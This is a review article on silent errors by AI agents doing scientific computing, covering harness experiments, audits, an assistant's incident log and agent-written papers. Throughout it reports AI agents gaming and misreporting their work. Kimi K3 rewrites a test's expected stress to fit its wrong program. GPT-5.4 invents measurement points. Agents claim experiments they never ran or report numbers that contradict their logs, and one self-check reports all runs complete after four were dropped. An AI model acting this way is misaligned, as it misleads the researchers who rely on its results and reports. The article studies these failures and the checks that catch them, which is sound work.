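Six of the models also worked as agents that could run and revise their code before submitting. Of 1,020 runs, 677 ended with a correct program, 249 with a wrong one and 94 without a submission, mostly because the agent had used up its token budget. Three language models read the traces of the 249 wrong runs and classified the weaknesses in the agents' checks, and a fourth settled the 145 cases where they disagreed. One run could have several weaknesses.

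| Weakness | Share of wrong runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too few situations | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a cube, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
| Checks are too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of its equations as confirmation that they were right |
| Test and program share a mistake | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in the same way in both |
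| Agent adjusts the test to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong program |
| Agent changes the program after testing | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna altered a formula and submitted the program without running it again |
| Tolerance is too large | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a result of zero would pass |

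The two most common weaknesses occurred together in 55 percent of the wrong runs. The vibration task shows how they combine. When every element is a regular cube, the formulas that convert an element's own coordinates into real ones reduce to a constant, so a mistake in them may have no effect. GLM-5.2 checked this constant for a cube, that its equations were symmetric, and that the program responded correctly when the whole body moved without deforming. Many wrong programs also pass all these checks, and GLM-5.2's program failed on a distorted mesh.

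These shares describe only failures, because Hamdi and colleagues did not classify the checks in the 677 correct runs. Some agents in those runs may have tested just as little and still been right. The classification also relies on language models' judgements, which agreed only moderately on some categories.

A harness can prevent untested changes with a simple check that the submitted code matches the code the agent last ran. SimpleAgent, the more basic of the study's two harnesses, did not make this check. It accepted a submission whenever the last code the agent ran had finished without crashing, and 14 of the 15 cases of untested changes occurred in SimpleAgent.

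Being able to run code helped agents write correct programs more often, but not reliably. With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5 percent chance of producing at least one correct program in three attempts (Pass@3), but only a 77.1 percent chance of getting all three right (Pass^3). A high Pass@3 is of little use to someone who can't tell which programs are correct.

### A separate tester

After seeing these failures, Hamdi and colleagues divided the work between two agents, a coder and a tester. The coder writes the program, and the tester writes tests from the task description and decides when to submit. The tester can run the program but does not receive its source code, so it is less likely to adopt the coder's assumptions. The coder receives comments and the names of failed tests, but not the tests. Each test runs again on every new version of the program unless the tester changes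 or removes it.

In one run, Fable wrote a program to simulate how a rubber-like material deforms. The program matched an exact solution for uniform deformation to about one part in 10¹¹. The tester, GPT-6 Astra, tried other loads and meshes, and the program failed seven of the 15 tests. A correction reduced the failures to four. Astra then shifted the whole boundary by the same distance. Every point inside should have moved by that distance too, but one moved by a different amount. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and its third version passed all 27 of Astra's checks and the independent evaluation.

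| Set-up | Correct programs (%) | Chance that three attempts all succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Astra alone, one reply | 82.4 | 68.8 |
| Fable alone, one reply | 87.1 | 79.4 |
| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 88.2 | 84.7 |
| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 92.9 | 88.8 |

Hamdi and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the comparison is uneven. Each model working alone wrote its program in one reply, while the pairs could run code, revise it and use up to two million tokens. The researchers did not test Astra or Fable as a single agent with the same budget, so the gain may come from running code rather than from separating the roles. They also designed the pairs after studying failures on the same 17 tasks. The two pairs differ by only four programs out of 85, which could easily be chance.

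A separate tester also helped little where both models were weak. The tester approved all 16 wrong programs that the pairs submitted. Fifteen were for the Specht element or for the version of the plate task in which the coder has to program it. Yet both models had scored 100 percent when they wrote tests for the Specht element in the earlier exercise, so a model whose tests reject every planted fault can still approve a program with a different fault.

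### Assembling an analysis from finished modules

Another approach is to give the model ready-made tools instead of letting it program the calculation. Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026) did this in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* with ESFlow, a system for analysing the output of the climate model E3SM. ESFlow has 24 tools, about 5,000 lines of Python in total, for tasks such as matching river gauges to grid cells or averaging rainfall over a river basin. Unit conversions are built into the tools.

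The language model reads a catalogue of the tools and writes a list of steps. For each step it names a tool, sets its options and states which earlier results to use. A conventional program checks the list against the catalogue and runs it. If a step fails, the program skips every step that depends on it, so an incomplete result is easy to notice.

Zhou and colleagues tested six models on seven tasks about rivers and water on land, with four runs per task. The models used ESFlow in one condition and wrote their own Python scripts from a description of the data in the other. When a run crashed, the model received the error message and could make up to three repairs. Each column of the table covers 168 runs.

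| Outcome | ESFlow, first attempt | ESFlow, after repairs | Own script, first attempt | Own script, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 137 | 143 | 9 | 15 |
| Silent error | 8 | 8 | 27 | 66 |
| Visibly wrong | 0 | 3 | 21 | 37 |
| Crash or missing output | 23 | 14 | 111 | 50 |

Repairing the scripts more than doubled their silent errors. Of the 61 scripts that no longer crashed, 39 gave plausible but wrong numbers. A mistake such as a missing unit conversion produces no error message.

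In one task, several models converted evaporation from millimetres per second to millimetres per day in the simulation's output but not in the observations. The unconverted observations would be 86,400 times too small. Subtracting them barely changes the simulated values, so a map that should show the simulation's errors shows its evaporation instead. In another task, five of the six models looked for extremes in river flow only after averaging the daily values by month, and averaging smooths out floods. As in Frochte and Schmidt's tests, different models made the same mistakes, so comparing their answers would not have helped to catch them.

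All eight silent errors with ESFlow came from o4-mini, a small model. It entered the period 1985–1989 as a list of two years, so the tools used two years of data instead of five. The list was valid, so there was no crash and no repair.

The comparison probably exaggerates ESFlow's advantage. On the journal's discussion page for *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, a referee asked whether the script-writing models could call the same tools as ESFlow. Those models were told to write standalone scripts, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having finished tools from the benefit of being restricted to them. The referee also noted that if the reference results came from the same tools, a mistake in a tool would affect both ESFlow's results and the reference results, and go unnoticed.

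Results also had to match the reference exactly. This is a strict standard, because a sound script that adds numbers in a different order can differ in the last digit. In one script counted as a silent error, GPT-5 ignored how much of each coastal grid cell is land, but its averages were within 1 to 2 percent of the reference, a difference some users would consider benign.

### Calculating simulation inputs with conventional code

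Taverniers and colleagues built a harness for simulating carbon dioxide storage. The model extracts the requested values from the user's text, and conventional code calculates what follows from them, such as the water pressure at each depth and the well settings. The model writes only the parts of the input file for which the harness has no rule. The harness accepts a simulation if it runs to the end, passes the physics checks and matches the request.

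The researchers added the parts of the harness one at a time to find out which ones mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 20 attempts with each setup, ten on each of two test problems.

| Set-up | Input files in a valid format | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation and examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With automatic corrections to the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
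| With calculated starting conditions and well settings | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Documentation solved the format problem, but none of the resulting simulations were acceptable. Before the last addition, all ten attempts at one problem had the wrong starting pressure and temperature, and nine of the ten attempts at the other had well pressures that did not fit the request. The structural corrections were still necessary, because when the researchers later switched them off and kept the calculated values, only 9 of 20 simulations were accepted.

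The team used these same two problems while developing the harness's rules, so the perfect final score does not measure how well the harness would do on new problems. The repair tests have the same limitation. The harness fixed three planted defects without altering anything else, but the researchers had chosen defects it already had a way to repair.

Taverniers and colleagues also switched off the input checks and planted seven defects to see which ones the simulation program and the physics checks on its results would catch. Five caused a crash or a failed check. One of the other two assigned the permeability of the storage rock, which lets fluid through easily, to the caprock, the dense layer that keeps the gas underground. That value is normal for rock and made no noticeable difference in the period simulated. The other was a negative density for the solid rock, which passed because the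 check on the results uses the density of the fluid.

The complete harness rejects a negative density before the run. It would have to compare each layer with the request to find the wrong caprock. One input check covers permeability, but it passes if any value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested one, so it catches large unit errors but not two swapped layers.

Physics checks can also miss a loss of numerical accuracy. When the researchers made the first time step 1,000 times longer and turned off a safeguard in the solver, the simulation passed every physics check, but its results differed from the originals by up to 8.6 percent.

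### Checks based on mathematics and physics

The system in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* uses general mathematical checks instead of rules specific to one kind of simulation. A model first turns the request into a specification of the region, equations, boundary conditions, starting state, desired outputs and tolerance. The judge's checks, described earlier, also cover whether the problem has a unique and stable solution and whether the planned method converges.

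The best evidence for this approach comes from 72 problems that 12 outside scientists had already solved in their own research. An independent coordinator collected all of them before the system attempted any. The system solved 64, or 89 percent, compared with 53 percent without the judge. Of the other eight, it rejected five, ran out of memory on two and gave a wrong answer to one. Three of the rejections were correct because those problems had no well-defined solution.

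The two remaining silent failures among the 134 test cases occurred near bifurcations, where a system can develop in more than one way. For example, a column under a growing load can buckle left or right. The equations also allow it to stay perfectly straight, but a real column would not. A program that returns the straight column satisfies the equations and the conservation laws but gives the wrong answer.

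Errors can also enter in the specification, which the checks mostly take as given. The model wrote wrong equations for four of 20 requests designed to cause trouble. According to the paper's results section, the judge caught all four, but the discussion section gives the detection rate as 75 percent.

In Sharma and Raman's method, Chain of Unit-Physics, a specialist writes the physics tests described earlier, before any code exists. The agents then revise their program until it passes. Sharma and Raman tried this on one task, calculating how long a hot hydrogen mixture takes to ignite. Two open models using the tests succeeded in four of five runs, and the fifth ran out of budget. The generated program's results differed from those of an expert's program by 0.003 percent on average.

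Several commercial systems failed the same task without the tests. Most of these failures were obvious, such as a temperature of about −56,000 kelvin. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro's program could turn an obvious error into a silent one. If the gas reached an impossible state, the program printed a message, set all rates of change to zero and kept running, so a later step could treat the output as a normal result.

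This comparison covers a single problem with models from 2025, and only one side had the expert's tests. The tests that Sharma and Raman list for this kind of reactor don't define ignition. In an attempt without tests, Llama 3.3 defined it as the moment the gas is 100 degrees hotter than at the start. A program with that definition could satisfy every physical law on the list and still report the wrong ignition time.

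### Checking tool arguments and recording substitutions

Errors can also arise when an agent passes a value to a tool, because a schema usually checks only the value's form. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on meaning. Conventional rules first check for missing fields, wrong data types and values outside a stated range. A language model then compares each value with the tool's description and the user's request. If a tool expects a stock symbol, the rules accept "Apple Inc." because it is text, but the model should identify AAPL as the correct symbol.

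The rules caught every error of form. GPT-4o caught 71 percent of the errors of meaning, GPT-4.1-nano 69 percent and Qwen-2.5-7B 63 percent, and none of the three models rejected a correct value. Newer models may do better. The rates cover all kinds of arguments, including text, so they may not hold for errors such as confusing dollars with cents. Removing the argument checks lowered the system's overall accuracy by only 1.5 percent.

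Checking each value does not help if the agent has replaced the requested method with a simpler one. *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, targets this problem, as well as agents that invent data when a source returns an error or read the documentation but don't apply it. The harness runs scientific programs in fixed versions and provides enough computing power for full-size simulations. It logs every action, and a verifier that starts without the earlier conversation reviews the work. Users can choose a different model as the verifier.

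The researchers tried the harness on three reproductions of published work, in optics, data-centre cooling and genetics. Three cases can show that the design is usable, but they are too few to estimate how many errors it prevents. The log makes a substitution traceable, but the verifier or a person still has to look for it.

### False alarms, cost and flexibility

A check that raises too many false alarms is of little use. Taverniers and colleagues tried adding a language-model critic that compared the input file with the request before the simulation ran. They gave it 12 valid files and 12 that each contradicted one requirement in a way chosen to escape the harness's other checks. The critic found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of the valid files and referred the other 11 to a person.

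If 10 of 100 files were defective, such a critic would flag all 10 and about 82 of the 90 valid ones, so only about one flagged file in nine would be defective. A person would still have to read nearly every file. The critic missed the targets the researchers had set in advance, and they left it out of their main evaluation.

Gecko's checker, by contrast, raised no false alarms but missed many errors. Its task was easier in one respect, because it compared single values with short descriptions, while the critic had a long file in which it could find something to question. The mathematical judge falls between the two. It flagged six of the 64 correct answers to the outside scientists' problems, and consultation resolved five of them. False alarms were also the main problem when researchers treated disagreement between different forms of a question as a warning, as described earlier.

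Running the checks takes fairly little time and money. The mathematical judge added 12 percent to the total running time on average. The coder and tester cost about 77 cents per program, compared with 45 cents for Claude Opus 5 in SimpleAgent and 87 cents in OpenHands, the study's other harness. Chain of Unit-Physics used about seven times as many tokens as Claude Code, which did not solve the task. These figures leave out the time experts spend writing tools, rules and tests, which may well be the largest expense.

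Restricting the model also limits what a user can ask for. ESFlow's lists of steps can't include conditions, such as leaving out a river if its record is too short. Zhou and colleagues report that when asked for an analysis outside the catalogue, some models assembled one from the available tools anyway. The harness for carbon dioxide storage needed new rules before it could simulate faults as surfaces that slide against each other.

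Finished tools also need maintenance, because a new version of E3SM may change how it stores a quantity, and an old tool may then keep running but return wrong numbers. The catalogue can also cause errors. During development, it listed several evaporation datasets without naming the variable in each file, and every model the researchers tested guessed the wrong name. The problem disappeared when the researchers kept one dataset per quantity and added its variable name.

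### Whether stronger models will make these checks unnecessary

Sharma and Raman expect models to write more accurate code without help as they improve, and the finite element study offers some support for relying on that improvement. Fable, writing each program in a single reply, had a 79.4 percent chance of getting three out of three right. None of the six models that worked as agents did better in either harness, although they could run and revise their code. Weaker models also had more to gain from working as agents. SimpleAgent raised the share of correct programs from 32.9 to 65.9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but only from 78.8 to 85.9 percent for Claude Opus 5.

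More capable models can make errors that are harder to notice. In the ESFlow experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the most capable of the six models, yet they produced 26 of the 39 silent errors that repairs introduced into scripts. They were good at getting broken scripts to run, but the method was often still wrong. With ESFlow's tools, the same three models matched the reference in 83 of 84 first attempts.

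Some errors also come from missing information. If a file gives a pressure without a unit, even a capable model may have to guess, and a rule that rejects numbers without units would expose the gap. Other checks might become unnecessary, but researchers would need to test the same strong model with and without them, on an equal budget, to find out which. Hamdi and colleagues recommend such a comparison for separate coders and testers.

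## Documented cases and audits of agents in use

Unlike in the experiments so far, nobody knows the right answer in advance when agents do ordinary work, so an error lasts until someone notices it. The evidence from such work comes from two simulation projects, an audit of scientific databases, the incident log of one personal assistant, and large collections of agent-written research papers.

### A beginner's simulation of a graphene reactor

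*False Summit and Silent Drift*, by Chi-Chun Chiang and Shih-Ming He, follows a researcher who simulated a graphene reactor in MOOSE in April and May 2026. In this type of reactor, methane passes over hot copper foil, breaks up, and leaves its carbon behind as graphene, a sheet one atom thick. The researcher had studied electrical engineering but never taken a course in fluid flow or heat transfer. Two coding agents wrote the input files, one running GPT-5.4 and later GPT-5.5, the other running Claude Opus 4.6.

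When the researcher asked for the whole simulation in one prompt, every attempt failed to converge, an error that is easy to notice. Building the model in six stages worked better, but silent errors appeared. The stages began with temperature alone, then added methane transport, gas flow and thermal expansion, and ended with graphene growth. The researcher set a numerical criterion before each stage, to be checked by hand calculation, an exact limit or a conservation balance, and did not count the agents' explanations as evidence.

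Both agents first made the transport error described earlier for a gas cooling in a duct. Here the gas heats from 300 to 1273 kelvin, expands and flows about four times as fast, but the formula left out the matching drop in density. Methane therefore seemed to disappear in the hot zone, where the copper foil would actually use it up. Methane dipped by less than one percent around the foil in one version of the model and fell to 27 percent of its starting value in another.

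One of the criteria exposed this error. With the surface reaction switched off, nothing consumes methane, so its fraction must be the same at both ends of the tube. The faulty models failed this test, and after the correction the difference was below 0.01 percent. The second stage included the same test, but it could not have revealed the error because the faulty and correct formulas agree when the density is constant, and the gas did not expand until the fourth stage.

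A wrong number also passed another criterion. GPT set the gas velocity at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The specified flow rate was 100.5 cubic centimetres per minute, which flow meters give for atmospheric pressure and 0 °C. The reactor's pressure is about 950 times lower and the incoming gas is warmer than 0 °C, so the actual flow rate is about 105,000 cubic centimetres per minute. Dividing this by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres gives 3.45 metres per second. The same calculation at the furnace temperature gives 14.6, so the agent may have used that temperature for the cooler gas at the inlet.

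The criterion for this stage was that gas in the middle of the tube should flow twice as fast as at the inlet. That ratio is the same at any speed, so the wrong inlet speed passed. The error remained for 13 more prompts, until the researcher recalculated the speed from the flow rate. The criterion also looks doubtful, because a factor of two is right for a round tube, but Chiang and He describe their models as flat two-dimensional sections, for which the factor is 1.5.

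### Physical arguments for wrong results

In the last stage, Claude wrote three versions of the growth model, each with different mistakes. The first left out the factor that slows growth as the bare copper runs out. In the second, Claude made a unit error, entering the molar mass of carbon as 12 kilograms per mole instead of 0.012. In the third, an inverted density formula made graphene cover 98.5 percent of the copper within half a second.

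Growth should take about 100 seconds, which is the number of places for carbon atoms on the copper divided by the number of atoms that settle there each second. The model was therefore roughly 200 times too fast. Yet it converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 100 percent, and the mass balance was almost perfect. Those were among the criteria for this stage, but the researcher had not set one for the speed of growth.

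When the researcher questioned the result, Claude justified it with the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which gas flows through the reactor. A low number means most of the gas passes through before it can react, so the methane level barely changes. This is true of the reactor, but it doesn't explain how quickly graphene covers the copper. When prompted twice more, Claude gave more elaborate versions of the same argument.

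When two of its models showed almost no reaction, GPT attributed this to a low Damköhler number, the same explanation it had given for a reaction 200 times too fast. Because GPT used it for opposite results, the explanation couldn't confirm either one. In these two models, the real causes were a faulty density formula in one and a similar fault plus the wrong molar mass of carbon in the other.

The researcher found Claude's mistakes by checking the equations and code by hand. A test with an unrealistically thick piece of copper exposed the fault in one of GPT's models. GPT had also set a rate constant about 53 times too low, and the researcher raised it until deposition became visible. Chiang and He acknowledge that this adjustment was for plausibility, not calibration, so the corrected models do not predict real growth rates.

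Giving the agents explicit requirements from published research reduced the number of prompts needed for the last stage from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude. But Claude's three faulty growth models came from the version with these requirements. The reductions are also uncertain, because one person ran all the versions and classified the errors, and may have learned from one version to the next.

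### Invented measurements in a fusion project

Experienced developers at Idaho National Laboratory ran into similar problems. Their program TMAP8 calculates how tritium, a fusion fuel, moves through reactor materials. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, by Bhave and colleagues, describes how the developers used agents to add two validation cases based on published experiments.

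One experiment measured how tungsten with a thin oxide layer releases deuterium, a form of hydrogen, as it heats up. The measurements were available only as curves in a figure, so the developers asked an agent running GPT-5.4 to read them off. As mentioned earlier, the agent made up some of the points. It also left out others, though it captured some complicated trends correctly. Invented points are especially harmful in a validation case, because a good fit to them would look like success.

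In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to reproduce a published model of a ceramic damaged by neutrons. Defects in the damaged crystal trap tritium, and heating repairs the defects and releases the tritium. The agent left out the term for this repair, so the model kept too much tritium trapped. The agent had followed the original article, which was unclear on this point. Automated checks alone did not reveal the omission, and finding it took critical human review and extensive testing.

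Bhave and colleagues still found the agents useful. With them, a developer who knew little about the physics finished a case in about six hours, while a comparable one had taken an experienced contributor four to five days, though this was not a controlled comparison. The project kept complete logs of the agents' work, but the summaries agents wrote of these logs for human readers sometimes obscured how the agents had made their decisions.

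### Information lost between a database and an agent

The developers at Idaho could compare the agent's numbers with the original figure, but when an agent queries a database, its user may see only what the software in between passes on. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 biological databases and resources that agents can reach through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools. A query goes through a wrapper, which adapts the database for agents, and then through the database's own programming interface.

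In their audit, Singh and colleagues counted a silent failure when a call seemed to succeed but the information was incomplete, altered or ambiguous, and neither the user nor the agent was warned. They confirmed 91 such failures in 198 test cases, 52 of which arose in the programming interface and 25 in the wrapper. In most cases, the information was already missing from what the model received, so a more capable model could at best have noticed the gap.

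These examples could lead to wrong numbers or wrong conclusions from them:

| Database | What the agent received | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| ChIP-Atlas, on where proteins bind to DNA | A score of 500 | The scale is logarithmic, but the agent read the score as a count |
| Expression Atlas, on gene activity | Values without a unit | Two different units are in common use |
| EMDB, on molecular structures | At most 1,000 search results | The database has more than 61,000 entries |
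| BV-BRC, on microbes | Genomes without quality measures | The wrapper removed the figures for completeness and contamination |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | An empty list | The agent had added a word to the search term, so nothing matched |

The ChIP-Atlas score is −10 log₁₀ q, where q is the expected share of false positives among results at least as strong. Every 10 extra points divide q by ten, so a score of 50 means q = 10⁻⁵ and a score of 500 means q = 10⁻⁵⁰. These values of q differ by a factor of 10⁴⁵, whereas counts of 50 and 500 would differ by a factor of ten.

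The search returns at most 1,000 results, so an agent that counts the rows it receives will report 1,000 whenever the true number is higher. The spreadsheet that cut off England's COVID-19 cases lost data in a similar way. In the audit, the agent usually told the user when it could not access a database, but often did not mention that a result might be incomplete.

A language model searched the documentation for likely failures, and each test targeted one of them, so the figure of 91 in 198 does not estimate how often ordinary queries fail. Singh and colleagues warn that the proportions are not representative. Many of the 91 failures involved no wrong number. In some, the only problem was that a database's website offers an analysis that its programming interface does not. The agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small model, so a stronger one might have interpreted the ChIP-Atlas score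 correctly.

### The incident log of a personal assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports failures in a personal assistant that ran every day for one user. Wu, an independent researcher, operates the assistant, which has about 40 scheduled jobs, including ones that summarise information and send the user a digest. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

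The user discovered about 70 percent of these silent failures by reading the assistant's messages and noticing something odd or missing. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, and 827 other automatic checks. The unit tests found almost none of the failures, but this is partly because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a failure that a test catches immediately never becomes silent.

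Most of the incidents did not involve numbers, but similar failures could affect scientific data. In one, a malformed character cut off a request to a language model, and the server replied with an error message. The program wrote that message to the same channel as its results, so the next step stored it as data. Another model, asked to find patterns in the data, then wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. Sending error messages through a separate channel kept them out of the data.

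In another incident, backups failed for 60 days because the operating system blocked access to a disk. It also blocked the diagnostic programs, and the system recorded their empty output as normal. A scientific program makes the same error if it records zero when an instrument or database rejects its request.

For months, 67 of the checks ran an empty command and passed every time. Wu discovered this after planting a fault to test a new check, which did not detect it. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them. The checks added afterwards would have largely blocked a repeat of 13. In 12 cases, the system had missed the problem because nobody had anticipated that kind of failure.

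The study covers one system with an unusually attentive user, and the 70 percent figure is a rough estimate. Wu and Claude classified the incidents themselves, and Claude had also helped build the system and draft the paper. The log omits failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study.

### Numbers in papers that agents wrote

A reader of a research paper is less likely to notice such errors than a user who receives similar messages every day. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared agents' papers with the work behind them. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 new papers. Nobody relied on the results of this benchmark, but the questions were open and the agents had to do each study entirely themselves.

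GPT-6 Astra compared each of the 135 papers with the agent's code, logs and output files, and found that 114 failed at least one test of integrity. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the records. In 90, the description did not match the code, and in 68, the agent claimed work it had not completed. The agents had been told that every number must match a log entry, and they could go back and review their work up to five times.

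GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents passed on none. A single failed criterion was enough to fail a paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed the judgements and found that 469 of the 2,376 individual criteria failed, which is about one in five, or an average of between three and four per paper. In one typical failure, the paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Agents rarely wrote made-up results directly into the code.

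Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to find out why the agents had missed these problems. In 58, the agent had accepted a weak check or ignored evidence against its result. In one of these, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to check whether everything had run, but based it on the same schedule, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

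GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers among others, so it may have favoured them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It ranked the companies' agents in the same order, which is some evidence against favouritism. But it passed 12 of the 30, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, and the two judges agreed on only 22. The figure of 114 therefore depends partly on which model does the grading.

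### Whether a wrong number was invented or misplaced

In these papers, 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers that people traced by hand appeared somewhere in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly misplace real numbers and seldom invent them.

One of their own tests weakens this conclusion. They added 7 to the last decimal place of reported numbers and searched the files for the altered values. The files contain so many numbers that about 88 percent of the altered values matched something, so an invented number would usually match too.

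Some individual cases are still convincing. One paper reported an accuracy of 0.9992 for its new method, but the files listed 0.99920 as the accuracy of the older method used for comparison. Others could be coincidence, such as a ratio of 1.57 that matched a running time of 1.57 seconds in the files.

To avoid such coincidences, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. People agreed with the program in 78 of 85 cases where it confirmed a number. But it failed to confirm most of the numbers that people could trace, so a missing confirmation is a reason to look more closely but isn't evidence of an error.

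### A ledger of 1.92 million numbers

Another project required its agents to record where their numbers came from. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the experiment, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Agents later recalculated some of the main findings from those files and reproduced every one they tested.

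This result is much better than the one in *Into the Unknown*, but the ledger may not be the reason. The topics were different, and the auditors were also agents, many running on the same model families as the agents that wrote the studies.

A number can also be wrong even when it is correctly linked to its output file. One agent reported an accuracy of 91.7 percent, which could have matched its output file, and then discovered that the answers had leaked into its test. Without the leak, the accuracy was 64.6 percent, which was no longer statistically significant. Other agents treated failed requests as data, as had happened in Wu's log. They plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

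The agents also drew conclusions that their numbers did not support. In 68 percent of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so the conclusion may be wrong even if the statistics are correct.

Reading only the text was a poor way to find such problems. Agents that refereed papers without running code caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When one editor turned referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the data, 77 of 156 major criticisms and 24 of 120 minor ones overturned the study's main conclusion. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that has produced 166 papers, and its review standard requires reviewers to check each manuscript against its code, logs and raw output.

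### Harm and error rates

None of these studies reports an accident, a retraction or harm to a patient caused by an agent's wrong number. They were not designed to look for such cases, so some may have occurred. Investigators could trace the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter to a single file because they had the file and its specification. To trace an accident to an agent, investigators would also need to know that an agent had done the calculation. According to Bhave and colleagues, researchers already use language models widely to write scientific code but seldom acknowledge it.

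The studies can't be combined into an error rate. Wu counts incidents but not correct messages. The ToolUniverse audit counts failures in tests designed to provoke them, and *Into the Unknown* counts papers with at least one defect. In the graphene, fusion and personal assistant projects, the people who reported the errors had also built or run the system. They kept better records than most users would, and may have found errors that others would miss.

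To measure how often agents make silent errors in real use, someone would have to check a random sample of everything an agent delivered, including results that looked fine. A ledger like the one for the 936 studies could supply the list to sample from. The checks would have to cover the data, the code and the method as well as the output files, since the files can contain the same error.

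## What accuracy benchmarks detect and what they miss

Unlike ordinary work, a benchmark comes with the right answers, so it can expose errors that looked fine to everyone involved.

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested a harness that lets an agent build simulations in Abaqus, using six standard problems with published answers and running each three times. After every step, the agent checked that its code ran and that the simulation matched the plan, and a stronger language model acted as the supervising engineer. In one run, the agent reported a stress of the right size but the wrong sign, confusing tension with compression. Neither the agent's checks nor the supervising model caught the error, and only comparison with the published value revealed it.

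A reference answer can also catch a mistake that a model makes every time. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to add three numbers called symmetry factors. In all four attempts, it found the right numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals, which gives about 0.09 instead of 192.

*OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate scientific software, describes 31 failed runs that ended because the agent decided to stop. In 18 of them, the agent declared the task done without noticing a wrong setting or a faulty export. It had checked at most row counts and file shapes. These checks can reveal a missing file but not a wrong value.

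### How close is close enough

Lei and colleagues accept any answer within 10 percent of the published one, because a sound simulation can differ by several percent if it uses a different program, mesh or element type. In their results for a tapered beam that bends under its own weight, all three runs gave stresses 7.0 to 7.8 percent above the published value. In their experience, genuine errors fall far outside the 10 percent range.

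Some unit errors don't, however:

| Mistake | Error in the value |
|---|---|
| Reading tonnes as short tons (the American ton) | −9.3% |
| Reading short tons as tonnes | +10.2% |
| Reading metres as yards | −8.6% |
| Reading yards as metres | +9.4% |
| Reading atmospheres as bars | −1.3% |

Four of these five mistakes pass if the result is proportional to the value. Other calculations enlarge or shrink the error. When a load hangs from the end of a beam, the beam's sag grows with the cube of its length, so reading a length in metres as yards makes the sag 24 percent too small, and the answer fails. A vibration frequency depends on the square root of the mass, so confusing the two kinds of ton changes the frequency by only about 5 percent in either direction, and both mistakes pass.

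A wrong unit can even make a result look more accurate. The stress in a beam that carries only its own weight is proportional to the beam's density. In the three runs with the tapered beam, the stresses were 7 to 8 percent above the reference. If the agent had entered a density 9.3 percent too low, they would have been 2 to 3 percent below it.

Lei and colleagues could have used a tighter tolerance for some problems. On a vibrating beam, all three results were within 0.04 percent of the reference. A tolerance of 1 percent would have accepted them and still rejected a result that confused one kind of ton with another. Benchmark designers could set the tolerance for each problem by solving it with several sound meshes, then introduce likely mistakes and check whether the tolerance rejects the results.

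A tolerance can also be too tight. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited SciCode, a widely used benchmark of scientific programming, and found 13 tolerances stricter than the method justified and one expected value that contained rounding errors from the original program. They also tightened eight tests that were too lenient, including one with a one-sided tolerance, which accepts an error of any size in one direction.

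A tester can base the tolerance for a measured quantity on its uncertainty. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, Zhou (2026) had agents reanalyse X-ray observations of Cygnus X-1, a black hole with a companion star. The agents compared 14 quantities with published values, and all 14 agreed within three standard uncertainties. But all ten that described how strongly the X-rays were polarized were lower than published. In one energy band, the agents' polarization of 2.58 percent passed even though it was about a quarter below the published 3.5 percent.

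The formula for the combined uncertainty treats the two results as independent measurements, but both came from the same observations and shared most of their random noise, so two correct analyses should have agreed much more closely. The agents reported the offset as systematic but did not find its cause. A related paper traced it to how the analysis weights the individual X-ray detections. The signs of the differences revealed the problem, which a score of 14 out of 14 would have hidden.

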